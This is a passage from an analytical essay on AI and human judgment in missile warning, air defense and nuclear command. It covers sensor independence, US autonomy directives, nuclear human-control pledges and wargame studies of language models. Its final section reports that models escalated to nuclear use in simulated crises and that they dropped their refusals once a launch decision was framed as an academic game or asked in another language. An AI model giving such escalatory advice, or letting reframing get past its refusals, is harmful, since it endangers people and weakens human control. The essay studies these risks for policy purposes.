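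Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, according to Brookings, applies the idea to unmanned weapons and calls it "tactical patience". A drone can move closer and look again instead of firing in self-defense, since losing a drone is better than killing a friendly pilot. This could work whenever only a machine is at risk. It would not have helped a Patriot battery that had to protect its own soldiers or a city.

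De-alerting nuclear missiles, so that crews cannot launch them at once, could provide more time. India has called for such measures and has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like waiting out an alarm, de-alerting is better suited to states whose submarines would survive an attack than to states with small, exposed arsenals.

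This position has the most support from the nuclear cases, but it is hardest to apply in air defense. A ballistic missile's flight time limits how long anyone can wait, and a second sensor may be too far away or too slow. When there is too little time to wait, the remaining options are better classification and procedures that route friendly aircraft away from the batteries.

### When AI supplies the picture

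People who rejected past alarms usually had some evidence from outside the system or person they doubted. Petrov's crew had a dim telescope picture, SAC's officers could compare two displays, and Arkhipov could see a signal lamp. A system that merges all the sensor feeds into one assessment saves time and may well be more accurate on average. But it can remove these separate views, or leave them where nobody has time to look.

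In a hypothetical case where ten false alarms occur for every real attack, an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real.

- A radar detects 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms. If it agrees with the satellite, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 percent.
- An AI summary, built partly from the satellite's data, also confirms 99 percent of real attacks but repeats the satellite's mistake in half of the false alarms. If it agrees, the chance rises to only about 17 percent.

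When two sources agree, an officer cannot tell whether the second independently confirms the first unless he knows where it got its information. Very confident wording from the AI would make this harder to judge.

Language models could also hide signs of a machine failure. In June 1980, officers doubted the missile counts partly because the numbers followed no sensible pattern. A model summarising the same data might have fluently described an unusual attack. It might equally have pointed out that the numbers looked like a fault, and nobody can know which without testing it on faulty data.

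The AI may also supply the options. Just Security describes a vision that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine incoming data and present commanders with proposed courses of action. A commander choosing from such a list formally has a veto, but if the list leaves out waiting for another sensor, he has to think of that himself. The wording of the options matters too. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to "ready" sounded like preparation but turned out to be the decision to fire.

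American targeting doctrine is moving from keeping humans in the loop to keeping them on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who read an unpublished revision of the doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may be accurate for current practice, but the new chapter is about future systems.

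Armed forces could keep some human judgment independent of the AI by having one crew member watch a raw sensor feed without seeing the AI's assessment. They could also slip deliberately wrong summaries into exercises so that crews learn how the system fails. Both measures require staff and training time, which the Army found hard to provide for Patriot.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The directive in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, Directive 3000.09), does not define its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. That is reasonable, but it means the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for the operator.

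Some of the more detailed provisions address problems in the earlier cases quite well. Displays must clearly indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, a division that was unclear near Karbala in 2003. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, which Gettysburg's watch team needed when their IFF failed.

The scope of the directive matters more for AI:

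- **Defensive systems.** Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against time-critical attacks are exempt, provided that they select only materiel targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description, so the type of system behind the mistaken shootdowns escapes the extra review.
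- **Advisory software.** The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. AI that only summarises a warning or proposes a course of action may therefore fall outside it. The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system would close part of this gap.
- **Waivers.** In cases of urgent military need, senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

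The exemption for defensive systems can be justified, because crews need them quickly and the armed forces have decades of experience with them. The directive still requires realistic testing of exempt systems, but outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

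A recent audit suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. Congress's audit office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Only three of the ten jobs in the division that teaches the guidelines were filled in February. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

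In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition does not require the correction to come before the harm. The 2023 directive has that requirement for operator-supervised weapons, so it matters whether the update keeps it.

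The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the dispute that preceded it. The Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic early in 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that refuses such changes vetoes a whole category of uses before any operator sees an alarm.

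In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would spell out in more detail what human judgment requires. Systems would have to record how their software selected targets and let operators intervene. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. That could eventually give crews a realistic idea of how often their alarms are wrong, which Patriot operators lacked in 2003. The House version is less specific. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

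### Who controls the decision to use nuclear weapons?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It covers only the final decision, so it would permit an AI system to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response.

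The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made an earlier and broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. "Informing" should include early warning, where all the nuclear false alarms began. But the American commitment is a statement of policy, which a later administration can change.

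| Text | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | Which actions are "critical" |
| US and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis and advice; any way to check |
| General Assembly, late 2025 | The whole nuclear command and communications system | What counts as human oversight |
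| Senate committee's bill, June 2026, not yet law | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | AI in choosing nuclear targets |

The 2025 resolution, the broadest of these texts, demands that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9 in favor, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, voted against it. Three of those governments had already promised something close to the resolution's main demand, so they may not have opposed that demand itself. Still, General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one lacks the support of most of the governments it addresses.

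India, another nuclear state, told the Assembly in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". Like the statement by Biden and Xi, this covers the decision but not the evidence for it.

Resolutions on other military AI have mostly produced discussion:

- In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a text on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views.
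- The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a 165 to 2 committee vote in 2024 for a similar report on other military uses of AI.
- A follow-up in 2025 passed the Assembly by 167 to 5 and arranged informal talks in Geneva. The United States, which had not opposed the 2024 text in committee, voted against it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

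### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when put in charge of simulated countries. In the best-known early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models run eight nations for 14 days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally including nuclear use, and none reduced tensions over the course of a game.

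The same paper describes a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions in which models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The country a model played also affected how aggressive it was. The paper also reports a rerun of an earlier wargame, in which two simple changes to how the user sets up the model substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for careful users, but it also means that a careless user, or one who wants aggressive advice, could push a model the other way.

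Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts' and models' responses broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Human players also escalate in wargames, so a high rate of escalation by models in the other experiments means little without such a comparison.

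In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare, and no model ever chose to concede or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a deadline. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a shorter deadline could make an AI's advice worse while also making the human less able to check it.

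The wording of the question matters too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one of two countries has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds of an escalating conflict and had nine models decide the tenth, varying only the language of the prompt. According to the paper's full title, readers who do not want a launch recommendation should ask in Japanese. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. Refusals that depend on such framing are a weak safeguard, since military planners routinely present real problems as games.

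Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that models were inconsistent even without a change of language. Five models responded to a military crisis in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and their advice differed substantially between repeated runs. For most models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the answer more than the model's built-in randomness did.

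These results are better evidence about models' willingness to escalate than about how they would handle missile warning. A game that offers nuclear options and rewards winning encourages models to use them, and in the game with no possible retaliation, launching wins outright. Many of the models are also out of date. Most importantly, the models play leaders who know what their opponent has done, whereas Petrov had to decide whether there had been an attack at all. None of these experiments tested whether a model would doubt a false report of an attack.

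Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give a model true warnings and false ones caused by faults it has never read about, and vary the deadline, the wording and whether a second sensor agrees. They would count how often it rejects each kind, as in the earlier formula for the value of a veto. They would need many different scenarios. Even if a model made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent, and 300 rewordings of one scenario would be much weaker evidence.
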